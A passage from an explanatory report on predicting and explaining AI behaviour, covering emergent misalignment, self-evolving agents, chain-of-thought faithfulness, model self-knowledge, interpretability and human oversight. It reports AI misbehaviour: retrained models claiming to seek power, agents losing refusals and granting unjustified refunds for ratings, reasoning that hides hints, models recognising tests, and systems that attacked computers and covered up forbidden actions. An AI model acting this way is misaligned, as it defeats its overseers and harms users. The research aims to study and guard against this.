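If z is one half and t is one third, the ratio in brackets is 2. With β at 10, the odds of acting are 1,024 to 1, so an observer can be almost certain that the model will act. With β at 0.5, the odds are only 1.4 to 1, and the model acts 59% of the time. These values of β are illustrative, but the behavior they produce resembles what Smolin and Wilder found. The most capable models came close to switching from one choice to the other at a fixed threshold, while weaker models' choices changed gradually and noisily with the inferred belief. Weaker models also tended to require a higher probability when the prompt presented the decision as a bet.

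Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's belief from some of its answers and used it to predict the others. For capable models, these predictions ordered a pair of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the best models, they remained accurate when the formula was applied to a new prompt format, a new domain or both. Simply asking these models for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers combined.

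This observer has much more information than one of Pacchiardi's assessors, which sees only the question, because Smolin and Wilder's method requires the model's other answers about the same patient or game. A hospital could ask a model how likely a patient is to have kidney disease and then predict whether the model will recommend a test, but it could just as easily ask for the recommendation. The method is more useful for checking whether a model's decisions are consistent, or for working out how they would change if the hospital changed the rule. A belief about one fact is also much less than a world model, and an observer who knew it could not predict from it which treatment the model would choose if a second drug held blood pressure fixed.

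### Short decisions and long tasks

Hägele and colleagues' results suggest that models' failures become harder to predict as tasks get longer, while Smolin and Wilder found capable models quite predictable. Task length probably explains part of this difference, since Smolin and Wilder studied single decisions. In one of their experiments, they had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about the same case and asked several times for a probability after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning the model had written. Each step in a long task builds on the last, so such differences can add up unless something corrects them.

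An observer who reads a model's reasoning can predict its answer better than one who sees only the question. But the reasoning is partly random, so this helps only after the model has written it.

The two studies also measure different things. Hägele and colleagues looked only at how errors divide into random and systematic ones, whereas Smolin and Wilder looked at all the answers. If a model is right 97 times out of 100 and its mistakes are random, an observer who always forecasts the correct answer will be right 97% of the time, yet the model's error-incoherence is 1. Some of Smolin and Wilder's models were also newer and more capable. Neither team applied both measures to the same models on tasks of different lengths, which would be needed to find out how much of the difference in results is due to length alone.

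Averaging several attempts makes a model's answers more consistent. When Hägele and colleagues averaged E attempts by o4-mini at each science question, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E and the bias stayed the same. Averaging works well for exam questions but is much less practical for an agent's actions, because an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't go back and try again.

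### Being right every time

A few mistakes in a hundred answers may not bother someone who checks every answer, but they matter a great deal if nobody does. A model that errs at random on 3% of attempts has about a 74% chance of making no mistakes in ten attempts, and about a 5% chance of making none in a hundred.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right on every repeat and every variant. The hardest part for all five was therefore solving easy tasks reliably, since each could solve them at least some of the time. Weaker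 models did far worse, and for one of the 18, the share of tasks it could solve once was 80 percentage points higher than the share it solved every time.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped the models much less with it than with text. This makes the models rather like car A, because a user can avoid much of the risk by not relying on them to read a picture closely.

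Kelly and colleagues built the prompts from questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries. The results therefore overstate how often models fail easy questions in general. But they show that a model with a very high average can still make mistakes that would surprise most users.

### Small changes in training

All of these experiments used frozen models. When a developer trains a model further, a natural forecast, that it will do more of whatever the new examples contain, can fail. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained a language model on requests for code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. They reported that the model became misaligned in many situations unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Edward Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect in smaller models and reported that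 experts surveyed before the original result was published had found it highly unexpected.

Knowing about the effect does not make such a model easy to predict. Graham and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 in the same way and asked the resulting model 20 times to describe itself. The original GPT-4.1 gave the same position each time, but the retrained model gave five incompatible identities. Across all 175 questions, the retrained model gave an average of about 2.4 positions per question. When it was asked about goals its developers had not intended, one answer was that it strove for maximum power, and another was that it wanted to make the world a better place by breaking rules where necessary.

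Betley and colleagues had reported that another model took on Adolf Hitler's persona after training on facts that are harmless one by one but together match his biography. Graham and colleagues found that the model was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" as when asked about its own identity. This looks more like a tendency to bring up Hitler everywhere than a character with views of its own. Observers may be able to forecast how often these models give hostile answers, but Muehlhauser's method of predicting an agent's behavior from its final goal won't work on a model whose stated goal changes on each try.

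Some of this inconsistency may come from damage to the models' general abilities. The model trained on insecure code scored 16 points lower than the original on school mathematics problems. However, other retrained models lost no mathematical ability and still contradicted themselves more often than the original. In two models trained on politically slanted answers about economics, adding an equal amount of harmless data restored consistency. Graham and colleagues ran only a few such trials, but the results suggest that narrow training causes much of the inconsistency. If so, these laboratory models may be poor guides to how a misaligned product would behave, since it would probably have trained on much more varied data and might pursue a bad goal more consistently.

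### Agents that learn from their own experience

Betley and colleagues chose their training data, but an adaptive system generates some of its own. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that change in four ways: by retraining on tasks they generate themselves, saving memories, collecting tools, and reorganising the steps of their work. Safety got worse in all four cases, although nobody was trying to make the agents unsafe.

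Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on a large Qwen model work through three rounds of ordinary software problems and summarise the strategies that had worked. They then gave it requests for harmful code. With the saved strategies in its context and no change to the model's parameters, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

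Another agent handled simulated customer-service requests for 100 rounds, and the researchers tested its safety every ten. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much worse. The logs showed that the change began when the agent granted an unreasonable refund request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. From then on, it associated refunds with good ratings. Similarly, a single reward can determine all the later choices of the two-option learner. Extrapolating from the first 50 rounds would have given the wrong prediction, but an observer who read the log at round 60 could have explained the change and probably predicted the next refund.

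Retraining had a more gradual effect. Shao and colleagues followed two Qwen models through 200 steps of training on coding tasks the models had set themselves. Safety declined steadily, so an observer could have seen the trend early and expected it to continue. The decline did not require harmful training data.

In the experiment on reorganising steps, the researchers let a program adjust an agent's procedure for 20 rounds to make it better at coding. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Under the new procedure, the agent wrote three solutions independently and then combined them or picked the best. This last step favoured detailed solutions, and in one case the agent picked a program that really contacted an attacker's server over one that only simulated the contact. Someone who inspected the procedure before running it would have had little reason to object,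 so access to a system's design may not be enough to foresee what a change will do.

In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent first built a tool for a harmless job and then was given a similar job in which security mattered. Across eight models, the agents handled the second job unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. For example, a tool for unpacking archives may work on ordinary ones but allow a malicious one to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer.

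Simple remedies helped only in part. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Extra safety training after self-training recovered only a little of the loss. Shao and colleagues' most successful remedy was to explicitly ask agents to check whether tools from the internet were safe, which raised one model's refusals of tools with hidden malicious code from 7.28% to 69%.

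Several of these tests were small or staged. The researchers wrote many of the memories themselves, and each stage of the customer-service experiment used only ten test requests, so a single request could change the result by ten percentage points. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. But all four kinds of change had effects in the same direction, consistent with what happened to Cursor's Composer. When feedback rewards only success at a task, an observer has good reason to expect the system to lose some of its unrewarded caution, even without knowing when or in what form.

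### From the laboratory to use

Experimenters usually use questions whose correct answers they know, because they need those answers to calculate bias and to record the successes on which an assessor is trained. Hägele and colleagues therefore used tasks with clear targets. When they let models answer safety questions in their own words, they could measure only how much the answers varied. Much of what people ask AI to do in practice has no known correct answer. For example, a user who wants advice about a divorce may not know for years whether the advice was good, and different users will need different advice.

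Small samples are also poor evidence about rare failures. If a model handles a task correctly 30 times in a row, its true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a laboratory would need about 300,000 attempts without a failure. A service that failed at that rate and handled a million requests a day would fail about ten times a day. These estimates assume that the test requests resemble the real ones, but even switching from one set of exam questions to another made PredictaBoard's assessors less accurate.

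People also change how they use a system as they learn what it does well. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a user who sends a model different requests after seeing it succeed or fail, and who may come to depend on it. Tests that use a fixed list of questions cannot detect this change. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the simulated customers could not learn from one another that the agent was granting refunds more readily. Real customers might well have done so, and their requests would then have given the agent more of the experience that had misled it.

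Test results for an adaptive system also go out of date. The customer-service agent would have passed a safety test at round 50 and failed one at round 60, with the same model and instructions. To catch the change, its owner would have had to keep testing the agent, or keep reading what it saved, after putting it into use.

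## Tests of whether explanations are true and useful

The log of the customer-service agent in Shao and colleagues' experiment was enough to explain why the agent began granting refunds too freely. But most of what a model has learned is in its parameters, which people can't read directly. Researchers therefore try to explain its behaviour in other ways. They score each input's influence on the output, prompt the model for an explanation, trace its internal steps, or replace it with a model simple enough to read.

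An explanation can be convincing but false. The usual test is to change the proposed cause and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Scoring the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to a model's output. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the case being explained with a baseline, such as a typical loan applicant. SHAP switches the inputs from their baseline values to their real ones, one at a time and in every order, and averages the change each input makes. Suppose a program approves a loan only if income and savings are both high, and the baseline applicant has neither. Whichever input SHAP switches second gets all the credit, so on average each gets half. Integrated Gradients moves all the inputs together in tiny steps from the baseline to the real case, and adds up what each one contributes.

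Both methods are "complete", meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the output for this case and the baseline output. They are also "linear", meaning that if a model's output is the sum of two simpler models' outputs, its scores are the sums of their scores. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that any method with both properties can do no better than guessing at some questions about what a model will do.

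Their theorem is about someone who uses the scores to choose between two claims about the model's behaviour near the case at hand, for example that a slightly higher income would raise the applicant's score or that it would lower it. Sensitivity is the chance of recognising the first claim when it is true, and specificity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true. If we take each for the model on which the person does worst, then

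sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin also gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The theorem requires that the models can bend often enough, which neural networks can, and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood the question is about.

For example, suppose two programs each add a part for income to a part for everything else. The table gives the part for income.

| Income | First program | Second program |
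|---|---|---|
| 30,000 (baseline) | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 45,000 | 0.425 | 0.600 |
| 50,000 (the applicant) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 51,000 | 0.515 | 0.480 |

Both methods give income a score of 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3 in both programs. An applicant who reads this as advice to earn more would be right only about the first program. The +0.3 is the total change in output between the baseline income and the applicant's, so it can be the same whether the output is rising or falling near the applicant's income.

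The score does correctly measure something else, namely how much of the gap between this applicant and the baseline comes from income. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same problem affects other common uses, such as checking whether a model that reads X-rays relies on something irrelevant to the disease.

This is a worst-case theorem, and a real model may be much less bent than the second program. If the income part were known to be a straight line, +0.3 over 20,000 would give the slope exactly. But someone who doesn't know the shape can't infer it from the scores. Simpler methods sometimes work better. The plain gradient, the slope at the applicant's position, is positive for the first program and negative for the second, so it gives the right advice about a very small change. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues favour running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Entering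 51,000 answers the applicant's question in one run. Changing 20 yes-or-no inputs one at a time takes only 20 runs, although testing every combination would take about a million.

Some explanation methods also fail a simpler test, because they produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have never learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects such results for attribution and several other methods. It compares them to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions. An untrained network still computes something, so its scores may be arithmetically correct, but they are not evidence of what a model has learned. Méloux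 and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against a specific alternative.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

Many language models now write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Explaining a model would be easy if this text gave the real reasons for its answers. Researchers test whether it does by giving the model a reason to choose a particular answer and checking whether the text mentions that reason.

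In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was a statement that a Stanford professor believed that answer was correct, and another was that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. In others, the answer appeared to come from the question's metadata, the automatic grader's key or unauthorised access to the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as the cause and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on it. The five text hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of the total.

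Models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It depended little on a model's size but a good deal on the kind of hint. Models acknowledged the stolen answers 79.4% of the time, the professor 53.9%, and their own supposed earlier answer 35.5%. So the reasoning was least informative about social pressure, which an ordinary user may exert without noticing.

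The share of cases counted as acknowledging a hint depends heavily on how strictly acknowledgement is judged. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. Searching for telltale phrases found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases, adding a panel of three AI judges for the unclear cases raised this to 82.6%, and Claude's judgments gave 69.7%. For the professor hint, the panel method found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of cases and Claude in 53.9%. Reasoning can easily mention the professor, then argue for the answer on other grounds as though the professor had made no difference. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the panel method and seventh by Claude's, so a buyer who wants the model with the most honest reasoning has reason to be wary of any single ranking.

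A rough keyword count found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, but the evidence doesn't support so strong a word, because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Whatever the cause, a user who sees only the answer will often not learn about the hint.

Planted hints work as a test because the researcher knows the cause in advance. But they reveal little about the rest of the model's reasoning, which it may describe falsely even when it mentions the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) instead looks for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. If a model answers "yes" when asked whether one thing is larger than another, and "yes" again when the two are swapped, at least one of its arguments reaches a false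 conclusion. Models trained to reason at length did better on such tests but were still not entirely faithful.

A model's written reasoning can leave out some causes of its behavior and still be useful for monitoring, as long as it usually mentions dangerous plans. It may be becoming less reliable for this purpose. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

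### What models know about their own habits

A user can also ask a model how it would behave. The answer is a forecast more than an explanation, but it is a good test of self-knowledge. If a model has special access to what drives its behaviour, it should forecast that behaviour better than an outsider with the same information.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine tests to measure how often nine models behaved in particular ways in different situations, running three of the models both with and without extended reasoning. The tests covered behaviours including biased decisions, lying under pressure, cheating for reward and breaking an organisation's rules. In the sycophancy test, each situation was an exam subject, and the researchers measured how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. They then compared the measured rates with forecasts,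 using a correlation that is 1 if the forecasts rise and fall exactly in line with the behaviour and 0 if there is no relation.

On this test, Llama-3.3-70B forecast that it would never give way, whatever the subject. When it saw the exact questions, its forecasts reached a correlation of 0.20. The average of how often the other models had given way reached 0.37, without using forecasts from Llama or the other models. Both correlations come from one model on one test, so the averages over all the models and tests give a fuller picture.

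| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's own answer, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's own answer, given its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4's answer, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model's own answer, given the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The same, but asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
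| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The most informative comparison is between the fourth and fifth rows, which differ only in the subject of the question. Asking the model about itself was no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models' answers about themselves mostly express a general theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text on the subject. The larger, newer models showed no detectable improvement in self-knowledge, though the data could not rule out a small one.

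The last row is a less fair comparison because it uses real measurements of behaviour that the models largely share. These measurements can be useless where models differ more, and their correlation was −0.09 on one of two tests of agents that had to follow a policy. There is also a slight sign of self-knowledge, since the forecasts that models made after seeing the exact questions added a little information to what other models' behaviour already gave. Some of this information could come from reading the questions well.

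Putting "you" in the question clearly made the answers more flattering. On the tests where a high rate is harmful, models estimated their own rate to be 15 percentage points lower, on average, than the rate for AI agents in general. A model's statement that it would not do something is therefore weak evidence that it won't.

This seems to conflict with Smolin and Wilder's finding that a capable model's stated probability of a disease predicts most of its decisions about the patient. But they asked about a fact in a single case, whereas a habit is what the model would do across many cases. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a habit may not be present anywhere in the computation that produces one answer. If so, a model would have to learn about its habits from a record of its behaviour, as anyone else would.

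### Tracing the steps inside

Interpretability researchers examine the network itself rather than relying on the model's own account. The network processes an input through many layers, each of which produces a large set of numbers called activations. Researchers look for features, which are patterns in these numbers that correspond to a recognisable concept such as "harm" or "refusal", and then trace how some features affect others as the network produces its answer. They can check a proposed cause by strengthening or weakening a feature and running the model again.

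Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested an explanation of a model's errors on a simple puzzle. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 of their two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance, when they added a sentence saying that the user would do something harmful with the answer. They found that features for detecting harm interacted with features for refusal, which stopped parts of the network from attending to the correct option. Weakening a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, recovering about 58 of the 67 wrong answers.

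This is much better evidence than a plausible story, because the explanation implied that a particular change would restore the right answers, and the change mostly did. Some wrong answers remain unexplained. The team presented the work as preliminary and chose the puzzle because the behaviour was easy to trigger and measure.

Attribution graphs, which map the features that led a model to a particular answer, work on several models but so far explain only a minority of prompts, according to the research round-up *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights July 25*. They can still help a developer investigate one strange answer, but a company cannot rely on them to explain whichever decision a customer complains about.

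Anthropic's natural language autoencoders use one model to describe activations in ordinary text and a second to rebuild the activations from that text alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that auditors used them on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and traced unexpected replies in Russian to badly formed training data. The auditors also found signs that the model recognised it was being tested in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven on which its written reasoning never mentioned this. The same method gave 4% on ordinary use, so the lowest of these figures are barely above the background rate. Accurate reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that the second model uses the words as a person would, so it matters that the descriptions did well on separate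 prediction tasks.

Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by discarding data that had made its readings noisy. Their version more reliably finds the intermediate ideas a model uses in its reasoning.

A concept that appears inside a model alongside a behaviour does not necessarily cause that behaviour. OpenAI researchers took 35 pairs of good and bad answers by a misaligned model to the same prompts, and ranked the model's internal features by how differently they contributed to the good and bad answers. Features labelled "outrage", "fraudulent" and "hacker" were near the top. The researchers separately measured whether each feature affected the model's behaviour.

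Some of the largest teams no longer mainly aim to understand a whole network. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it was turning away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems it could solve directly, with measurable progress. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic over the past year. His team used to focus on breaking a network into understandable parts and describing how they fit together. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring activations for misbehaviour that never appears in the written reasoning. One reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this behaviour.

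Full understanding may still be possible despite the change of priorities, and some researchers have become more hopeful about it. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that many researchers misread the main evidence when they concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which would make neurons nearly useless for explaining a network. Hardly any neurons in the last layer of an early image model were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata believes that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters, but calls this a working hypothesis.

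If he is right, a major obstacle would be gone. But explaining a decision also requires showing how thousands of understandable neurons combined to produce it, just as knowing what a contract commits you to requires more than knowing every word in it.

### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models they can read instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She objected in particular to explaining a complicated model by building a simpler one that imitates it. If the imitation agreed with the original in every case, the original would be unnecessary. If it agrees in 90% of cases, in the other 10% it explains a decision that the original did not make. Even where the two agree, they may have reached the result for different reasons.

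When a model is simple enough to read, its mechanism is the explanation. Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has at least five points, with three for a steady job, two for savings and two for having repaid an earlier loan. An applicant with only savings and a repaid loan has four points, so the bank refuses, and anyone can see that a steady job would have changed the result. The applicant who wondered about earning another 1,000 could see that it would make no difference, because the rules don't count income, without using SHAP or running the program again.

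Keenan and Sokol (2023), in *Mind the Gap!*, accept the case for readable models where the stakes are high, but point out that building them takes more work and more knowledge of the subject than adding an explanation to an existing system. A points table may work well for loans, where the inputs are few and already have names, but nobody has a short list of rules that can translate a novel or find a fault in a large program. A readable model can also become unreadable as it grows, because someone can follow one rule out of 2,000 without knowing which of the others will override it.

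A person can read a rule without knowing why it is there. The points table doesn't show why a job counts for more than savings, and if the bank derived the points from past decisions, it may have copied the prejudices of its earlier staff. To find out, an applicant or auditor would need to know how the bank arrived at the table.

### Explaining the version that acted

The two-option learner is as readable as a model can be, but explaining its choice still requires its log. Every method described here has the same difficulty with systems that adapt, because an explanation holds only for the version of the system that acted.

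Suppose a lender's program refuses an application in January, learns from new loans in February, and faces a complaint in March. Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy was to run the model again with a slightly different income. Doing so in March would show how the new version treats the applicant, but that version might approve them even with the old income. The lender can answer the complaint properly only if it has kept the January version, or can rebuild it from an earlier version and a complete record of what the program learned in between.

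Attribution scores can change even when decisions stay the same. If two inputs nearly always rise and fall together, such as salary and income tax, a program can rely on either and get almost the same results. Retraining may make it rely on one instead of the other. An applicant could then be told in January that salary mattered most and in March that tax did, though both versions would treat an ordinary applicant the same way.

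Outside researchers have already had trouble comparing results because a model may have changed between tests. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning acknowledged hints 39% of the time. When Young tested the model, partly to repeat their experiment, the figure was 74.8%. Young's hints were more explicit and his judge applied a broader standard, but the online service that ran the model may also have updated it in the meantime. Without a saved copy of the version that Chen and colleagues tested, nobody can tell how much each of these factors contributed to the difference.

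Training a model to explain itself can change the behaviour it is meant to explain. Blandfort and Pawar retrained four models, each on records of its own measured behaviour. The models learned to forecast some of that behaviour, but the training also changed it, so their forecasts partly described the models as they were before retraining. A pollster whose announcement changes the vote has a similar problem, but here a single correction may not be enough, since each new round of training can change the behaviour again. The gains in forecasting also did not extend widely to other kinds of behaviour.

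The saved state has to include any memory the system keeps, and the log has to contain the output and the full input, including any documents or results from tools. This can be a lot to keep. A company that released a new version of a model every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does with Composer, would have about 1,750 versions after a year. It wouldn't need to analyse them all, but it would have to keep every one because it can't know in advance which version a customer will ask about.

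With the saved state and the input, an investigator can work out why the system acted as it did, as far as the available methods allow. Explaining how the system got into that state requires the history of its learning. In the case of the odd Russian replies, a feature inside the model might have explained why it replied in Russian on one occasion, but the developers also needed to know that faulty training data had caused the tendency, so that they could correct the data.

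### Accurate explanations that people can follow

Yampolskiy argues that some decisions of advanced AI cannot be explained in a way that is both fully accurate and comprehensible. Such systems could not explain some of their decisions accurately, and people would not understand some of the explanations they could give. A complete account of one decision by a very large model would list every calculation that contributed to it. Reading a trillion parameters at one per second would take more than 31,000 years, so any account short enough to follow must leave something out.

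Keenan and Sokol reply using the work of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who saw society as made up of communication. In his theory, information never passes directly from one mind or system to another, and each constructs its own picture from what it observes. A lawyer and a doctor who hear the same account of an AI's diagnosis will therefore understand it differently, and neither will reproduce the AI's internal state, just as people don't reproduce one another's. On this view, communication succeeds if the recipients can accept or reject the new information with enough confidence for their situation.

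Keenan and Sokol conclude that an explanation should be more like a conversation. No single explanation can suit everyone, because people differ in what they know and what they want to find out. A patient might ask what would have led the system to recommend a different treatment, while the doctor might ask whether it had taken an earlier operation into account. Each answer would help them ask a better question. Researchers have built simple versions in which users choose which facts to vary, but the systems available when Keenan and Sokol wrote could not hold a full dialogue of this kind. Language models now hold such conversations fluently, though the tests of their written reasoning show that fluent answers may omit factors that influenced the model's output.

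This reply questions whether anyone needs the kind of explanation that Yampolskiy shows to be unavailable, more than it refutes him. His argument is strongest if an accurate explanation has to be complete. But the statement "with an income of 51,000, the program would have approved you" can be entirely accurate while leaving out nearly everything about the program. It is also easy to understand, and anyone with the right version of the program can check it. Yampolskiy's conclusion still matters for decisions that depend on many small influences, none of which would have changed the result alone, and for an AI that used concepts people could not grasp. In those cases, a short accurate statement may exist without telling the person what they need to know.

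Luhmann's standard is also too weak by itself. An applicant may be confident that a higher income would help because SHAP gave income a score of +0.3, but would be wrong about the second program. A user may be equally satisfied by a model's statement that it never gives in to pressure. Both exchanges could pass as successful communication. In the conversation that Keenan and Sokol want, some answers would therefore need to come from running the system or from its records, so that the person asking, or someone acting for them, can check those answers.

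## Experiments on human judgement alongside AI systems

Few people who use an AI system will ever trace its internal steps or rerun an old version of it. Writers who doubt that anyone can fully predict such systems therefore tend to ask only that a person understand the system well enough to judge when to rely on it, overrule it or stop it.

A person overseeing an AI system must be able to foresee where it will fail, notice when it fails, or supply knowledge it lacks. Otherwise, they will slow the system down without making it safer. Researchers have tested people on all three abilities, mostly with systems that stayed the same throughout the experiment. Such systems should be easier to oversee than adaptive ones, because what people learn about them stays true.

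### Guessing where a model will fail

Nobody can try a language model on everything, so people look at a few answers and infer how well it will do elsewhere. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) describes how these inferences can make the more capable of two models perform worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people find easier. Users of the first model soon learn to give it only arithmetic, and it makes no mistakes. Users of the second may well conclude that it can do any mathematics. If they give it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it will get a third of them wrong.

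To study such inferences, Vafa and colleagues asked people online how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how the model had answered a different question and asked again. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, and trained a small language model to predict when people would change their minds. They used it to estimate what people would come to expect of eight AI models, and compared these estimates with the models' real answers.

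The score depends on b, the probability a person assigns to an answer being correct. A correct answer scores b and a wrong one scores α(1 − b), where α is larger when mistakes are more serious. The total is then divided by the highest possible score. With α at 1, which suits someone who will use a model whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, GPT-4 came first of the eight models with 0.569. With α at 99, for someone who wants to be 99% sure, it came last with 0.379.

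That last place may be partly due to chance, since the best score at α = 99 was only 0.392 and the scores come from a sample of 500 pairs of questions. When α is so high, nearly all of the score depends on the questions that the model gets wrong. A score of about 0.38 means that people would still give the model roughly a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. GPT-4 made fewer mistakes than the weakest models, but people were about as bad at foreseeing them.

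Experience does not always correct such expectations. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing that they aren't. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), users who had formed a view of a model's reliability on one task applied it to other tasks. This works for judging people, since someone who can do hard calculus can nearly always do easy calculus, but it works poorly for models, which Kelly and colleagues found can still fail at things that people find simple. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people assumed that whatever is hard for a person is hard for a language model too.

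*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which AI made management consultants much better at some realistic tasks and worse at others that looked similar. A consultant who could tell the two kinds of task apart could have used AI only where it helped.

Specialists may do better within their own subject. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether language models could predict the results of scientific experiments, and asked human experts to rate how difficult and how feasible each prediction was. Models were right more often about the experiments that experts rated as easier and more feasible. The models' own ratings were a much worse guide to their accuracy. This trend over many questions doesn't show that an expert could tell which particular answer will be wrong, but it suggests that predicting when a model will be right depends at least as much on knowing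 the subject as on knowing the AI.

### Catching a mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more of a system's mistakes when they can see how it works, in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a program that added up fixed amounts, such as $350,000 for each bathroom. Some could see these amounts, while others saw only the final price. The program used either two features of the flat or eight.

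People who could see the workings of the two-feature version were the best at predicting what price it would give. Yet they followed it no more closely on ordinary flats, where they would have done better to accept its price. People who could see the workings were also worse at correcting it when it was badly wrong. The researchers invented one flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. Everyone who had the program's help overestimated this flat's price compared with people who had no help, and those who could see the formula stayed closest to its mistaken price.

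Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the figures had distracted people from the flat. Seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference when the researchers added a warning that the combination of rooms was unusual, or when people wrote down their own estimates for all the flats before seeing the program. So the harm came from how the researchers presented the formula, and a simple change could remove it. The formula was also useful to the researchers, who used it to work out which flats the program would estimate badly.

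The participants were members of the public with little at stake, but specialists make similar mistakes in their own field. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

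Hospitals would probably not buy a product that was wrong so often, so these figures do not carry over directly to practice. Practice may not be safer, though, because readers who encounter a mistake once a month may be even less prepared for it than readers who encounter one every few minutes.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. This bias can lead people to follow bad advice, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Some of it comes from reluctance to do extra work. The report cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. Participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when corrections took more effort, and those with favourable views of AI also corrected fewer.

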